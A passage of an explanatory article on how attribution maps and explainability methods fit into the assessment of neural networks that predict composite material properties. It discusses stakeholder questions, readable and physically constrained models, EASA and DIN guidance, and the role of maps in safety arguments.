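One map can't serve everyone because people have different questions about a model. A regulator may ask whether a protected attribute such as sex unduly affects hiring decisions. A physician may ask whether a model relies on a feature with no biological relevance, and a developer may ask which inputs the model ignores. For a composites network, an inspector may want to know whether the microscope lamp affects the prediction, and can test this by varying the lighting. A designer may want to know where extra fibre would help, and can simulate the altered structure. A researcher may want to know what controls yielding, and needs evidence about the material itself.

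Haufe and colleagues set the same condition as Wilming and colleagues for diagnosing models, making scientific discoveries and choosing interventions. A highlighted feature must be statistically associated with the target. An inspector who only wants to know whether the lamp affects the output doesn't need that condition, but does need to know whether the model uses the lighting as a shortcut or as a correction before deciding what to do about it.

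Formal definitions still require some judgement. Haufe and colleagues accept that nobody can formally prove that a definition matches what users meant, so they recommend that teams from several disciplines agree on it. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) similarly includes purpose in its definition of an explanation, requiring that an explanation be provably correct and measurably help a particular group understand something in a stated context.

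### Models that are readable or constrained by design

An engineer could also use a model that needs less explanation. For Young's modulus, a straight line fitted to fibre volume fraction might be accurate enough, and its slope has a clear meaning. For yield strength, the engineer could add a few measurements of fibre spacing. However, someone has to choose the measurements, and the model can't use anything they leave out. With enough data, a convolutional network can do better, as it did on the porous structures of Li and colleagues.

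Readable weights can also mislead, as the weight on the drift sensor would. Haufe and colleagues conclude that interpreting even a simple model reliably requires knowing how the data arose.

Physical constraints rule out particular errors but don't make the whole model interpretable. Averaging a network's predictions for an image and its mirror image makes the result exactly symmetric, though it requires a second run. Integrated Gradients is linear, so the map of the averaged prediction also flips correctly if the reference is symmetric. However, the averaged network could still rely on perimeter.

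Ismaili and colleagues left sea surface temperature and land fraction out of the inputs so that their network would rely less on fixed geography. Constraining a network doesn't guarantee better predictions, though. Karamov and Karamov's physics-constrained network was slightly less accurate than their ordinary one.

### What assurance documents ask of explanations

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers explanations in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with one as a team. The paper sets out a first group of objectives for developers who will seek approval, but EASA says it is neither definitive nor detailed guidance at this stage. One of the paper's use cases is finding damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images of aircraft.

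EASA divides explainability between AI assurance and human factors. AI assurance includes explanations for development and for analysis after operation, along with learning assurance, which concerns errors in the data and the training process. Human factors includes operational explainability. A map that helps a developer find a fault therefore serves a different purpose from one that helps an inspector use a prediction.

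In a 2026 discussion paper on its approach to AI in aviation, EASA describes assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. That evidence includes requirements, validation, robustness tests, performance monitoring and control of the data. Transparency and explainability concern the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand the system. EASA recommends considering these themes together rather than as separate checklists. An attribution map could help people understand the system, but it doesn't measure reliability.

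Binding rules are still in development. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation.

*DIN SPEC 92001-3*, from the German standards institute, covers explainability in any field. DIN (2023) describes it as a guide to suitable methods throughout a model's life and as a basis for writing specific requirements. DIN also states that it is not itself a requirements specification, so a supplier can't prove that a map is adequate merely by citing it. Haufe, who co-wrote it with Olschewski, Bluhm and colleagues (2023), lists it among frameworks still too abstract to give concrete rules for particular uses.

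### Where a map fits in a safety argument

A safety argument is a structured case, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a composites network, the main claim might be that its strength predictions stay within an agreed error for structures with 20 to 44 per cent fibre and radii close to 0.516 micrometres. Validation data support that claim directly. They should include structures outside the original selection, such as those with closely spaced fibres that the simulation program at first failed to mesh.

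Uncertainty estimates indicate how far to trust each prediction. One common estimate is the spread between the predictions of several networks trained on the same data. However, if all the networks had learned to use perimeter, they could agree closely on a wrong answer for small fibres. Operating limits address this problem by excluding fibre sizes that the validation data don't represent. Software can enforce these limits by measuring the fibre radii in each image before accepting a prediction.

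A map belongs earlier, in the search for hazards. If it outlines the fibres, the network may be relying on perimeter, and the radius test checks whether it is. If the network fails, the engineer either retrains it or restricts the permitted radii, and cites the test and the limit as evidence in the argument. The map stays in the record as the reason for running the test. Maps can also help engineers investigate individual errors. Palar and colleagues similarly recommend using local explanations for critical failures and anomalies after checking a surrogate's overall behaviour.

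Showing maps to operators alongside predictions needs separate evidence that the maps help them. Haufe and colleagues cite studies in which explanations did not improve the combined performance of people and AI, and one in which people accepted recommendations whether or not they were correct. Before relying on a map as a safeguard, an engineer would need to test whether operators reject more wrong predictions with the map than without it.
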